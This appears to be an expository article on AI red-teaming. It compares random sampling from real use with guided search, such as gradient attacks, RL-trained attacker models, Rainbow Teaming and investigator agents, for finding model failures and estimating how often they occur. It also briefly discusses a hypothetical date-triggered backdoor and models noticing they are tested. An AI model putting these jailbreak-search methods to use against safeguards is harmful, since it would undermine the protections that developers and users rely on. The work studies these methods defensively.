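# Guided search and random sampling in AI red-teaming: which finds more failures, and how search distorts estimates of their frequency

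## Failure frequency, random samples and guided search

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, often before its release, to find out how it fails. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The red team may consist of people, such as chemists or security specialists, or of other AI systems that write the test inputs. The usual target today is a large language model, a program trained on text that responds to written prompts. A common exercise is jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), one advantage of red-teaming over fixed sets of test questions is that a red team can adapt its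 tests to the particular system.

Red teams used to deliver mostly descriptions of weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards numbers, often the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks judged to have worked. Whether this rate also estimates how often the model will fail for its users depends on how the red team chose its attempts. A red team could break a model in half of its attempts even if the model fails for users less than one time in a million. Testers can draw inputs at random or steer towards inputs that look likely to cause failures. Steering may find more failures for the same money, but it also changes what the count of failures means.

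A tester may want to know whether a failure can happen at all, how often it will happen in use, or how easily an attacker could cause it. One confirmed example shows that it can happen. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates this question from questions about rates and argues that a reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that the model is capable of it, while tests that find no failures are very weak evidence against a rare capability. How often the failure happens in use depends on what users type as well as on the model. How easily an attacker can cause it depends on the attacker's skill, number of attempts and access to the system.

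The answers can come apart completely. Suppose that a meaningless string of characters reliably makes a model print instructions for a poison. Then the failure can happen. It almost never happens in use, because nobody types that string by accident. For an attacker who has read the string on a website it takes no effort at all. (If enough people read the website, their prompts become part of ordinary traffic, and the frequency in use goes up as well.)

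Software engineers made a similar distinction long before language models. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished debug testing, which probes a program for defects, from operational testing, which runs the program on the inputs it will receive in use to see whether it fails. Evaluations of AI models often serve both aims at once. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) list these aims as stress-testing a model in situations that rarely occur in ordinary traffic, and working out what it will do wrong in deployment and how often.

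### Inputs and their probabilities

A failure here is an output or action that meets a stated criterion for unacceptable behaviour. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether it does. Every failure count or rate depends on that criterion. Kaur points out that a stricter judge flags borderline answers and so raises the measured rate of harm.

The operating distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs arrive when the system is in real use. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Failure frequency is the probability that one input drawn from the operating distribution leads to a failure. Frankl and colleagues write it as a sum. Let Q(x) be the probability that input x arrives, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then the failure frequency is

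p = Σ Q(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The formula has two ingredients, and a change in either one changes p. A company that sells the same model first to schoolteachers and then to chemists has changed Q without touching f. *Reliability*, in this sense, belongs to a system together with its users, a point that *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) carries in its title.

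Failing inputs tend to fall into related groups, called failure regions, in which every input leads to the same failure. For example, one region might contain all the ways of asking for a forbidden recipe in the form of a bedtime story. Frankl and colleagues defined a region as exactly the set of failing inputs that some change to the program would fix. They avoided the word "fault" because two competent programmers may fix the same failure with different changes, and so disagree about what the fault was. A region's frequency is the total probability of the inputs in it. A region may contain an enormous number of inputs and still have a tiny frequency if users hardly ever send any of them.

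Random sampling means drawing tests from a fixed distribution without using the results of earlier tests. People often use the term "random testing" without specifying the distribution, which is a separate choice. Uniform sampling makes every possible input equally likely, while distribution-matched sampling draws from the operating distribution (the inputs the system receives in use) or a close copy of it. Only distribution-matched sampling directly estimates how often the system fails in use.

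A uniform sample of possible inputs can differ greatly from the inputs a program receives in use. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the example of a program that reads radar signals. Real signals are highly structured and the overwhelming majority of possible inputs have no structure, so a uniform sample is unlikely to contain even one signal that could occur. A payroll file is just as unlike a file of random entries. Text is a more extreme case, since almost every possible string of characters is gibberish. Uniform sampling makes more sense for small numerical programs, and *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) used it on twelve of them. That paper's "failure rate" is the number of failing inputs divided by the number of possible inputs, which equals the failure frequency in use only if users send every input equally often.

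A log of past conversations is the obvious source of realistic inputs for a language model. Williams and colleagues drew user messages from de-identified ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Each logged message was equally likely to be drawn, so requests that users make often also appeared often in the sample. The sample closely resembled real use, but it left out business customers, programmers using the API, and conversations with attached files.

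Researchers without such logs have to estimate the operating distribution some other way. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates one from benchmark datasets, which are standard collections of test questions, and uses each dataset's size to represent how often users ask that kind of question. This is enough to try out a statistical method but is weak evidence about any actual population of users. Hamlet doubted that every program has an operating distribution, since the inputs to a large program may all be special cases, with behaviour on one unrelated to behaviour on another.

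Guided search replaces the fixed distribution with tests chosen to find failures sooner. The tester chooses each test using earlier results, gradients (calculations from the model's internals that show which small change to an input would push the output towards a failure), or an attacker model trained for the job. A red-teamer who rewords a refused prompt and tries again is doing guided search by hand. Frankl and colleagues distinguish a failure region's failure rate, which is the chance that an input from real use lands in the region, from its detection rate, which is the chance that a test does. A good search raises the detection rate without changing the failure rate.

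### One input, many outputs

Frankl and colleagues assumed that a repeated input always gives the same result. That is usually not true of language models, because they pick each next word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and compliance on another.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often repeated replies to the same harmful prompt differ, using four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each of 876 prompts was sent five times at each of four temperatures, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) between repeats. A judge model labelled every reply as refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the five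 repeats. Some of this variation came from the judge. Even at temperature zero, where the choice of words should involve no chance, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts changed label. Models this small are also a poor guide to the size of the effect in today's strongest systems. Even so, one reply to a prompt is a sample of the model's behaviour on that prompt.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns each input a probability instead of a yes or no. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. In the sum above, f(x) can then take any value from 0 to 1, and p becomes an average over the randomness in both the input and the model's reply.

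Two models with the same failure frequency of 1 in 1,000 can behave very differently. One might fail on every prompt with probability 1 in 1,000, while the other always fails on one prompt in every 1,000 and never on the rest. A tester who draws fresh prompts and takes a single reply to each cannot tell them apart, but one who repeats prompts can. Ten replies to each of 1,000 prompts amount to 10,000 tests of the first model but only 1,000 tests of the second, each run ten times. Repetition also helps attackers, because a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 tries.

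### The arithmetic of random sampling

Suppose that testers draw n inputs independently from the operating distribution and take one reply to each, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Each test fails with probability p and passes with probability 1 − p. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The expected number of tests to first failure, counting the failing test, is 1/p. The testing literature calls this number the F-measure. One program studied by Chen and colleagues, *airy*, failed on a fraction 0.000716 of its inputs, which predicts about 1,397 tests to first failure. Uniform random testing took 1,381 on average over 3,000 runs. If p is small, the chance of seeing a failure within 1/p tests is only about 63%.

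Often the tests find nothing, and the formula then works backwards. Testers ask how large p could be before so clean a run would be surprising, where "surprising" conventionally means a chance below 5%. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n tests without a failure put the failure rate p below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply this rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. Kaur gives a matching figure for AI, where a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure.

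The rule does not depend on the size of the system, which Hamlet found odd in 1985. By the standard calculation, just 45 clean tests give 90% confidence that a program works at least 95% of the time, regardless of its size or how many inputs it accepts. Hamlet thought 45 was far too few. So few tests suffice because the rule only limits how often failures occur under the distribution that supplied the tests, and leaves open whether failing inputs exist. Even a small bound can allow many failures when a system is used heavily. Ten thousand clean tests put p below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300,000 failures per billion queries, and Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day.

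### A mild failure and a severe one

Suppose a model has two failure regions, M and S. Failures in M are mild, such as inventing a quotation, and an input from the operating distribution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling there. Failures in S are severe, such as giving detailed help with a weapon, and the chance is 1 in 1,000,000. For simplicity, assume the model fails on every input in either region. Testers can run 10,000 tests.

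| Distribution-matched random sampling | Region M | Region S |
|---|---|---|
| Failure frequency | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected hits in 10,000 tests | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one hit in 10,000 tests | 99.995% | about 1% |
| Tests to first failure | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tests for a 95% chance of at least one hit | about 3,000 | about 3,000,000 |

The random sample finds region M and gives a fair estimate of its frequency. It will almost certainly miss S, and testers would need 300 times their budget for a good chance of finding it even once.

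If the same testers use a guided search that lands in S on half of its tests, they find S after two tests on average. They can report that the severe failure exists, and they have learned something about how easily an attacker with the same tools could reach it. But 50% is the search's detection rate, and as an estimate of failure frequency it is too high by a factor of 500,000. The rate could have been the same if users hit S once in a thousand inputs or once in a billion, because the search doesn't choose its tests based on what users send. If the rest of its tests stay close to S, the search may also miss M, which causes 1,000 times as many failures in use.

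How much a region matters depends on the harm its failures do as well as their frequency. Frankl and colleagues deliberately counted every failure as equally bad, and by that measure a team that repairs S but not M has achieved almost nothing. If one failure in S does more than 1,000 times the damage of one in M, S matters more.

Testers with a limited budget have three options. They can sample inputs in proportion to how often users send them, so that each failure represents a known share of real use, and accept that they will probably miss regions like S. They can search, reasoning that a severe failure needs fixing however rare it is, and accept that they won't know its frequency. Or they can search and then correct the estimate with importance sampling, which gives each failure less weight the more the search favoured the input that caused it.

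## The case for testing on inputs that resemble real use

When tests are drawn from the operating distribution, a failure that users meet ten times as often as another is also ten times as likely to turn up in each test. Testers therefore don't have to guess which failures users will meet most, because the frequent ones tend to appear first and get repaired first. After the repairs, a fresh sample from the same distribution gives an estimate of how often the system will still fail.

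Counting the failures that a search finds is a poor substitute for testing on realistic inputs, because failures differ enormously in frequency. In Adams's classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* calculates that fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

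Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) made the same complaint about neural network testing in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. Testers often search for adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a network go wrong. If those inputs are unrealistic or hardly ever occur in use, the search probably wastes testing resources. Zhao and colleagues proposed looking instead for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in operation.

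### A model of testing and repair

Earlier comparisons of testing methods, such as Hamlet and Taylor's simulations, mostly asked how likely each method was to find at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead compared methods by delivered reliability, meaning how rarely the program fails in use after testers have repaired everything they found. Practice was divided in the 1990s, with little evidence for either approach. Most companies relied on debug testing, which deliberately probes for defects, while the "Cleanroom" school of software development largely replaced it with operational testing.

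In the model, a program has several failure regions that don't overlap. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ in real use and a detection rate dᵢ under debug testing. Testers run T independent tests and notice every failure. Each repair removes the whole region without creating a new one.

A region survives only if all T tests miss it, which under debug testing has probability (1 − dᵢ)^T. A surviving region adds qᵢ to the failure frequency and a repaired one adds nothing. The expected failure frequency after repair is therefore

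Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T for debug testing, and

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T for operational testing.

The second formula has qᵢ inside the bracket because operational tests hit a region as often as users do. Both formulas have qᵢ outside the bracket because the value of a repair depends on how often users would have encountered the failure, no matter how testers found it.

If there is only one region, debug testing does better whenever d is greater than q. Now suppose the same resources allow either T_D debug tests or T_R operational ones. When d and q are small, debug testing does better if d · T_D is greater than q · T_R. So if each search test takes 50 times the resources of an operational test, it must be more than 50 times as likely to hit the region for search to do better.

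### When each kind of testing wins

When there are several regions, debug testing is sure to do better if it has the higher detection rate on every region. Frankl and colleagues thought that most testers probably trust debug testing because they believe it meets this condition, which they called a very strong assumption. When the assumption fails, testers can end up in what the paper calls the "debugger's nightmare". They find and repair one failure after another, but users would hardly ever have met any of them, and the region that causes most of the trouble is still there.

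In one of the paper's examples, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs, with 1% in one large failure region and 0.1% in each of five small ones. Testers can run six tests and want to bring the failure frequency down to 1% or less, which requires repairing either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester divides the inputs into six parts, each containing one region, and runs one test in each part. Each small region has a 50% chance of being hit, and the large one has a 1% chance.

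The debug tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, against 9% for the operational tester, but only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, against 5.8%. The debug tester's chance of reaching the target rises to 18% if its tests hit each small region 70% of the time, and to 100% if they never miss. Even at a 50% hit rate, the debug tester does slightly better when measured by the average failure frequency that remains after testing, which is 1.24% against 1.44%.

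Debug testing can also leave a more reliable program even when it is less likely to find a failure. In another example, one region has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and nineteen others have 1 in 10,000 each. The debug tester is good at finding the first region but rarely finds the others. After 400 tests, the operational tester is more likely to have seen a failure (69% to 64%), but the debug tester leaves the more reliable program because the failure it finds is almost always in the first region. This advantage is small and disappears at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the expected failure frequency is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with debug testing. Frankl and colleagues admitted that they had to choose the numbers carefully to get this result.

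They did not favour either method in general. A tester who knows roughly where the large failure regions lie can do far better than operational testing, but without that knowledge, sampling from real use may work better. The results also depend on luck. Pizza and Strigini, in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extended the comparison to programs of varying quality. In preliminary results from this work that Frankl and colleagues summarised, a debug tester who does better on average over many programs also gets more variable results, and so more often leaves a program unacceptably unreliable.

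Operational testing is clearly better at showing how reliable the finished program is. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and operational testing to the driving exam. The paper imagines a company that will accept a customer-support model only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures in billing-dispute conversations is below 2.5%. By the rule of three, 120 independent, representative conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The number of failures found by debug testing, however large, would not show whether the model meets this requirement.

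Testers have to draw the sample after the last repair, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, so confidence in the repair has to come from running the repaired program without failures. This is a particular concern for language models, because retraining a model to remove one failure can change its replies to unrelated prompts.

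### The mild and the severe region again

In the earlier example, users hit the mild region M once in 1,000 inputs and the severe region S once in 1,000,000. Suppose one team runs 2,000 representative tests. The chance that at least one lands in M is 1 − 0.999^2000, or 86%. If that happens, the team repairs M and the failure frequency falls to 1 in 1,000,000. A second team runs a search that finds only S. Repairing S leaves a failure frequency of 1 in 1,000.

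The first team may miss M by chance. Averaged over finding and missing M, the failure frequency after its work is about 1 in 7,300, still far lower than the second team's.

The ranking of the two teams reverses if an S failure does more than 1,000 times the harm of an M failure, or about 870 times after accounting for the 14% chance of missing M. Frankl and colleagues suggested applying their model separately to each level of severity. That makes the comparison fairer, but 2,000 representative tests would still have only a 0.2% chance of finding S.

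### When nobody knows the operating distribution

All of this assumes that testers know what users will send. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) lists the lack of a precise operational profile among the usual reasons for preferring debug testing. Hamlet wrote that software commonly passes tests that copy its working environment as closely as possible and then fails badly on live data.

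A wrong guess about the mix of inputs can greatly change a model's estimated score. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of users' questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is 87%. If those proportions are reversed, it is 59%.

Developers of popular language models can test on realistic inputs more easily than most software companies could, because they can replay logged conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. Outsiders usually can't get such logs, but OpenAI reports that predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were surprisingly accurate.

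If the log is short, testers can give a range for the failure frequency instead of a single number. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides inputs into kinds and estimates each kind's share of use with the imprecise Dirichlet model. In the model's standard form, if m of M logged inputs are of one kind, that kind's share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). The constant s, often set to 1 or 2, controls how much weight the model gives to possibilities that the log hasn't ruled out.

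Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of chemistry questions and 0.1% of everything else, and let s be 2. If a log of 100 questions contains no chemistry, chemistry's share could be from zero to about 2%, so the overall failure frequency could be between 0.1% and 0.3%. If a log of 10,000 questions contains none, the upper end of the overall failure frequency falls to about 0.102%.

However, collecting more of last year's questions won't show what users will ask next year. The usual remedy is to monitor the service and test again when the users or the model change. This works for gradual change but much less well against attackers, who deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail and can change the distribution of inputs overnight. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* accepts this limit and leaves security to a separate assessment.

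### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so harmful that even a tiny frequency matters. Littlewood and Strigini discussed the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That requirement still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

They asked what a long run without failures tells an observer who starts with no opinion about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is

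t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to about 114 years.

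Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini gave data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 while total testing time rose by a factor of 12. Frequent failures appear early, and each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. A developer's good record helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it fails next time is still 1 in 12.

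Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because testers can run thousands of conversations at once. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing would take only 16 days. For a chatbot, the number of tests matters more than the hours they take. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. At a cent per test, that would cost $30,000, which a large developer can easily afford. A bound of one in a billion would cost $30 million.

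With millions of tests, the judge's errors may be a bigger problem than the cost. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. If one reply in a million is a real failure, 3 million tests should produce about three. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 will also raise about 300 false alarms, and someone has to check every flagged reply to find the real failures. A judge that misses real failures is worse, because the run appears free of failures when it isn't. Littlewood and Strigini also denied the common claim that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

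Debug testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates either. Frankl and colleagues thought only debug testing had some hope of improving a program whose remaining failures are extremely rare, but it may still hit the wrong regions or none at all. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, reported better reliability from a combined method, using probability calculations and simulations. In the two-region example, the natural combination is to use the first few thousand tests on a representative sample, which will probably find M, and the rest to search for S.

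## The case for searching for failures

In the two-region example, users hit the severe region S once in a million inputs, so 10,000 representative tests would almost certainly miss it. If the model answers a billion queries a day, its users will hit S about 1,000 times a day. Jones and colleagues point out that tests can miss such failures even if the test questions come from exactly the same distribution as real use, because there are so many more queries than tests. They add that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. In that case, nearly all the tests in a representative sample cover inputs that carry very little risk.

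Some users also search for failures. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to over 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) quotes the company's explanation that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this particular attack. Traffic logged before the release couldn't have contained an attack that users devised afterwards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained to resist a fixed set of attacks remain vulnerable to people who change their strategy. Testers have to search as well to learn what such people will find.

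A failure that almost never happens today may also become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet. Until then it behaves exactly as its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. Such a model would almost never fail in today's traffic, but in January 2032 it could fail on nearly every input. A more ordinary change is that developers keep giving AI agents more tools and permissions. Anthropic describes failures it produced in artificial scenarios as "early warning signs" that developers should address before giving agents more authority.

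Finally, a severe failure may be worth repairing however rare it is. *BLOOM-WILT*, which presents a method for finding rare misbehaviour, argues that an example of a failure is more useful than its probability. Developers can study the transcript to find the cause, train the model not to repeat it, or use it to improve a monitor. They have good reason to repair a severe failure without waiting for an estimate of its frequency, because an attacker or a change in circumstances could make it much more frequent. A failure that really happens once in a trillion inputs may not deserve a week of work, but testers seldom know that a failure is that rare.

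### How a search chooses its next test

The main guided search methods differ in how they score each attempt and how much access they need to the target, the model under test.

Gradient methods change a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tester chooses a reply that would count as a failure, and the search measures how likely the target is to give that reply. The gradient estimates which replacement tokens would raise this probability most. The search tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Testers need the target's weights, the numbers set by training, to compute gradients. Developers have these for their own models, but outsiders have them only for models whose weights are public.

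Testers can instead train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which requires only the target's replies and a judge. The attacker writes prompts, the target answers and the judge scores the answers. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. Perez and colleagues used this method to find questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. Since an attacker that cares only about the score may drift into gibberish, or into one repeated question, testers usually train it to maximise

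average score − β · KL(attacker, reference model).

The KL term measures how far the attacker's word choice has moved from an ordinary language model's, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Iterative rewriting doesn't require any training. In *BLOOM-WILT*, an auditor model plays the user in a conversation with the target, and a judge scores the conversation from 0 to 10. The auditor then reads some of its earlier conversations with their scores, plans a new strategy and tries again. This part of the method also needs only the target's replies. A second part steers the target's choice of words towards the unwanted behaviour, which requires reading the probabilities the target gives to each possible next token, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

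Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts and looks for variety as well as success. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) stores its prompts in a grid, where each cell combines, for example, a category of harm with a style of attack. At each step the search picks a stored prompt and a cell to fill. A "mutator" model rewrites the prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge assesses the answer (*RainbowPlus*, 2025). The new prompt takes the cell if it does better than the one already there. Moving prompts between cells is useful, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

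### Why near-misses matter

All of these methods need some unsuccessful inputs to score better than others. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million prompts and the judge reports only pass or fail. Until the search finds its first failure, every prompt gets the same score, so the search does no better than random sampling.

A popular training method called GRPO makes the problem easy to see. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had an attacker write 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, and scored each prompt 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. GRPO then reinforces or discourages each prompt according to

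(score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores.

If all 16 prompts in a group fail, the numerator is zero for each of them and the attacker learns nothing from the group. About 4% of Tava's attacks succeeded early in training, which was enough for 39% of groups to contain both successes and failures. If only one attack in a million had succeeded, about one group in 62,500 would have been useful. At 1,536 attacks per round, the first success would have taken about 650 rounds on average.

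The usual solution is a score that measures how close each attempt came. Suppose the target gives a failing reply a probability of one in a trillion after one prompt and one in a billion after another. Neither failure is likely to appear in any practical number of tries, but a search that uses the probabilities can favour the second prompt, which is a thousand times more likely to produce one. When the target returns only text, a judge can score partial success. Bullwinkel and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score replies between 0 and 1 for relevance, harm and detail. It also scored the attacker's prompts, so the attacker got some feedback even when the target refused everything. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) reports the same shortage of feedback for very rare behaviours at the research group Transluce, which now uses a smoother score called the propensity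 bound.

Partial credit can also mislead a search. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to make GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, state falsehoods. The attacker's score was a classifier's confidence that the reply was false. In the main experiment, they trained the classifier on 20,000 GPT-3 statements that people had marked as true, false or neither. The attacker learned to steer GPT-3 towards political misinformation, and the classifier labelled 74% of the replies false. For comparison, they trained another attacker against a classifier built from an existing set of true and false claims. This attacker exploited a weakness in its classifier, which labelled 95% of the replies false even though they tended to be toxic or violent text that made no factual claim.

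Some failures may not have any near-misses. Hilton's imaginary model would respond normally to both a crude forgery of a newspaper from 2032 and a nearly perfect one. A search based only on the replies couldn't determine which forgery was closer to triggering the failure. Hilton hopes that methods that examine the model's internals can find the hidden check directly.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

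The most successful attacker that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies with over 40% of its questions, compared with 3.7% for questions from an untrained model. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so training led the attacker to repeat that approach.

Maximising the score encourages this. If one prompt works 90% of the time and another works 80% of the time, an attacker scores highest by always sending the first. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that even when many prompts work equally well, training reinforces the few that the attacker happens to find early and gives it no reason to look for others.

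In Tava's three runs, the variety of attacks fell to about 62% of its starting level while the success rate rose. Tava investigated the cause in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). At each of the 72 updates in the original runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, so an attacker that learns from its successes learns from a narrower set. In new runs, the attacks became less varied even when the target never changed. By the end of the main new run, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words, even though attacks with other openings still worked about half the time. Tava ran each condition only once and used small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

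A larger KL penalty keeps the attacker more varied, but Hong and colleagues found that it also makes the attacker much less effective. The penalty holds the attacker close to an ordinary language model, which may be bad at red-teaming. Their method adds two other terms to the objective. An entropy bonus rewards randomness, but an attacker can earn it by choosing at random from a small set of very different prompts. To prevent this, a novelty reward gives more points to prompts that differ from all earlier ones in wording and in meaning. In tests on small, older models, an attacker trained this way found at least as many toxic replies as the standard one, with much more varied prompts.

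Casper and colleagues included a diversity term in the attacker's reward, which favored prompts that differed from others in the same batch. When they removed this term from the GPT-3 experiment, the attacker wrote the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. In another experiment, where the goal was to elicit toxic text, the attacker trained without the term wrote little except "would" and "you" and drew no toxic replies. With the term, 31% of replies were toxic. So a diversity term can help an attacker find any failures at all.

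Encouraging variety doesn't always work well. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training and raised it on other kinds, but with some settings it made training collapse. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two recent techniques for preserving randomness under GRPO, and neither solved the problem. The measure of variety matters too. In Tava's follow-up, attacks on the same request shared few three-word phrases throughout training, even as their meanings grew more similar. A novelty reward based only on wording might not have detected this. *Rainbow Teaming* avoids the problem by letting a new prompt replace only the one in its own cell of a grid. However, the grid covers only the categories its designers thought of.

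### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers, called investigators, that can search for many behaviours. An investigator receives a description of a behaviour, or the exact wording of a reply, and writes a prompt meant to produce it.

They first collected a million ordinary pieces of text, had the target continue each one, and trained the investigator to work backwards from the continuation to the original text. This taught it to write prompts on the right subject. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired reply, and training favoured those that made the reply more probable. At this point it collapsed, mostly onto prompts that told the target to repeat the desired words. Li and colleagues therefore trained further investigators in rounds, each with the score

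log P(reply | prompt) − λ · log Q(prompt | reply),

where Q is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would write the same prompt. The number λ sets how heavily a prompt loses points for being one that they would already have found. After a round of "repeat after me" prompts, the next investigator had to find something else, such as placing a table of relevant facts before the text.

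Combining the investigators from all four rounds raised entropy, the measure of variety, from 0.40 to 1.43. The average prompt became less effective, but the best of several became more effective, which matters more to someone looking for a single example. The combined investigator made a small Llama model state a chosen misconception in 85% of cases within 25 tries. Pooling the separate rounds raised this to 93%, but used 75 tries.

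Li and colleagues needed the target's probabilities for training, but testers can train on an open model and try the resulting prompts on a closed one. Prompts found on the small Llama model worked on a much larger Llama model for 98% of harmful requests, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26%. The Claude figure fell to zero when the initial training data excluded real users' conversations, so the investigator may have learned those attacks from people.

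More recent agents choose among several tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an investigator can ask a second model for varied prompts, run them all on the target and read the results. Other tools let it examine or alter the target's internal activity. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one Anthropic agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

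### Prompts that nobody would send

The main objection to searching for failures is that it finds contrived inputs. *BLOOM-WILT* itself notes that red-teaming methods often find prompts no user would type, or replies the target would almost never give. This matters less when the concern is attackers, who will send any prompt that works. But even attackers have a reason to prefer natural language, because developers can easily detect and block gibberish.

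Perez and colleagues wanted failures that ordinary users might meet, so they started from a language model that already wrote fluent questions and penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour. At most 19% of their trained attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those in a set written by paid human adversaries. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), later work added a separate penalty for gibberish. *BLOOM-WILT* lowers the score if the auditor tells the target to misbehave. Some of its scenarios are still contrived, and a capable target may notice that it is being tested. To address this, it proposes starting from real users' messages and holding longer conversations.

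Li and colleagues built naturalness into the mathematics. Their objective adds a reward for variety, with weight a, and a reward for prompts that a language model considers probable, with weight b. If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

P(prompt) · P(reply | prompt).

This is Bayes' rule. If P(prompt) were the operating distribution, the investigator would produce failing prompts in the same proportions as users do. But P(prompt) comes from a language model, which may be a poor guide to what users send. In one experiment, Li and colleagues also set a to 0.6 and b to 0.1. With those weights, the ideal investigator favors natural prompts only in proportion to P(prompt) raised to the power b/a, or one sixth. If two prompts work equally well but one has a millionth of the other's P(prompt), the investigator will still produce it a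 tenth as often.

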